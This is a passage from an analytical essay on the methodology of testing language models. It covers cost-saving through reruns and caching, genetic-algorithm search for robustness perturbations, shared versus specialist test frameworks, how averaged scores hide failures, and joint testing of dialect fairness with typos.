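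Testers can also cut the number of runs. Repeatability, efficiency and calibration can often use the outputs of the robustness tests, which leaves five attributes that need their own runs, 300,000 runs in total. Running only 20 of the 100 inputs five times, and the other 80 once, reduces the total to 108,000. Both savings depend on storing the full outputs along with times, token counts and any probabilities. Inspect lets users score saved logs, so they can try a new comparator without rerunning the model.

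Zheng and colleagues suggest caching, sampling and smaller models as other ways to save money. Caching means storing a reply and reusing it when the same request is repeated. Tests of repeatability can't use caching, because a stored reply never varies.

### Choosing perturbations by search

Another way to save money is to run only the perturbations that find the most faults. In a 2025 study, Hyun and colleagues searched for small groups of relations that exposed many robustness failures while using few tokens. They started with 240 relations from METAL and allowed combinations of up to four, such as deleting some letters and then swapping others. Each candidate group contained 3 to 30 relations, single or combined.

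They used four genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, combine parts of the better ones, make random changes and repeat. Single-GA gave failures and tokens equal weight in a single score. NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D treated them as separate goals and returned a range of compromises. The baseline was a random search.

The experiment covered sentiment analysis and summarisation with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Each round used 50 texts from a pool of 600, and every algorithm ran 30 times. (The study gives the maximum number of rounds as 2,000 in its list of settings and 1,200 elsewhere.)

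All four algorithms beat random search for both tasks and both models. MOEA/D found the best-scoring groups, but its advantage over Single-GA was negligible or small in three of the four cases. It also took about 13 to 19 hours per run on sentiment analysis, while the others took roughly four to six. On summarisation it took nearly ten times as long as the others. Single-GA therefore looks like the better choice for most testers.

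The advantage over random search is probably exaggerated. In the published pseudocode, random search kept a new group whenever it exposed more failures, regardless of how many tokens it used, but every method was then compared on both failures and tokens.

Simple perturbations did surprisingly well, and only about a third of the relations that the four algorithms selected were combinations. Leet spelling, added random words and synonyms appeared among the top 20 groups in every case, and Hyun and colleagues call them "silver bullets". That label seems premature after two tasks, since leet spelling had a below-average violation rate when Cho and colleagues tried it on other tasks.

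Combining perturbations also creates a problem with the oracle. A synonym should leave the output unchanged and an antonym should change it, so the expected output is unclear when a text contains both. Hyun and colleagues used the similarity between the original and altered texts to decide which kind of perturbation the combination resembled more. But adding "not" to a long review can reverse its meaning while barely changing its similarity score. A framework with conditions of use could reject any combination whose expected output it can't derive.

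The search runs the model many times, using about 3.5 million tokens per repetition, so it is worthwhile only if testers reuse the selected group of relations, for example on each new version of a model. That group's violation rate is not an estimate of how often users will encounter a fault, because the search chose relations that exposed failures.

The experiment tested only robustness. Hyun and colleagues plan to extend the search to fairness and explainability, but the search would need a different goal. A search for the most failures per token would tend to drop demographic groups with few violations, so the tester could no longer show that the model treated those groups equally. Ordering the tests avoids this problem because it keeps them all. Zheng and colleagues describe a fairness study by Giramata and colleagues that used the diversity of sentences to decide which relations to run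 first. This order revealed faults sooner than a random one.

### One general framework or separate specialist tests

A general framework makes results easier to compare, because its tests can share inputs, model versions and comparators. Zheng and colleagues complain that separate studies define failure differently and often omit basic details such as the number of runs. A general framework can record these details automatically and let testers assess several attributes from the same outputs.

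But the hardest parts of a test are often the least reusable. Hu and colleagues had to work out which facts were legally relevant to particular crimes before they could test sentencing for bias. That work doesn't help test whether a search system confuses "with alcohol" and "without alcohol". A framework loose enough to accept both tests provides no way to judge whether either is any good. Sharing parts can also spread errors. If every test of free text uses the same faulty comparator, all their results will be wrong in the same direction, while tests built separately might produce conflicting results that reveal the problem.

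A shared framework should probably run the models, restore states, store outputs and record untested pairs, while specialists supply the relations, evidence and comparators, along with their conditions of use and measured errors. Zheng and colleagues' proposal would fit this division. They call for public collections of validated relations that list their assumptions, suitable tasks and known limitations. A hospital that uses one model for one task may still do better with a single specialist test, since it would gain little from comparisons across tasks.

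### Why one overall score can hide a failure

When a framework averages scores across attributes, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose model A scores 0.98 on seven attributes and 0.40 on privacy, while model B scores 0.90 on all eight. Model A's average is 0.91 and model B's is 0.90, so model A ranks higher even though it often leaks private information. Changing the weights can change the ranking, but high scores can still offset low ones. Setting a minimum score for each attribute avoids this.

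Averages can also hide failures within a single attribute. If a model correctly answers 95% of 900 questions in standard English and 55% of 100 questions in a minority dialect, its overall accuracy is 91%, while the average of the two groups' rates is 75%. Inspect can report each group separately and calculate either overall figure, but by default it pools all the samples, which gives 91%.

Combining scores can also hide how a model failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a wrong answer from a missing one, such as a refusal. Both count as zero by default, and averaging repeated runs removes the labels. A medical assistant that refuses 20% of questions would then get the same score as one that answers those questions wrongly, although the wrong answers could do far more harm.

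### Testing attributes together

Separate scores can still miss a failure that appears only when two conditions occur together. Spelling errors in a minority dialect are a good example. A robustness test might add typos to standard English, and a fairness test might compare standard English with correctly spelled dialect. Neither covers a dialect speaker who makes typing errors. Suppose a model's accuracy is as follows:

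| | No typos | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 90% | 87% |
| Minority dialect | 88% | 70% |

In the joint test of robustness and fairness, typos lower scores by 18 points for dialect speakers, 15 more than for speakers of standard English. The separate tests don't reveal this difference, since the robustness test shows a loss of only 3 points and the fairness test a gap of only 2. The joint test also needs its own validity check, because a program that checks altered texts against the rules of standard English may wrongly flag dialect spellings as errors.

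Gupta's reliability tests are an example of joint testing, since they varied the wording of requests and the rate of tool faults together. The success rate reportedly fell from 96.88% with neither change to 84.0% with both, a larger drop than rewording alone caused. The exact figures are doubtful because each condition had 80 runs, and neither percentage of 80 is a whole number.

Joint tests require more runs. For the same precision, measuring whether typos do more harm in one dialect than another takes about four times as many runs as measuring their effect in one dialect. The tester needs four conditions instead of two, and about twice as many runs in each. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, so testers will usually have to choose the combinations their users are likely to meet.
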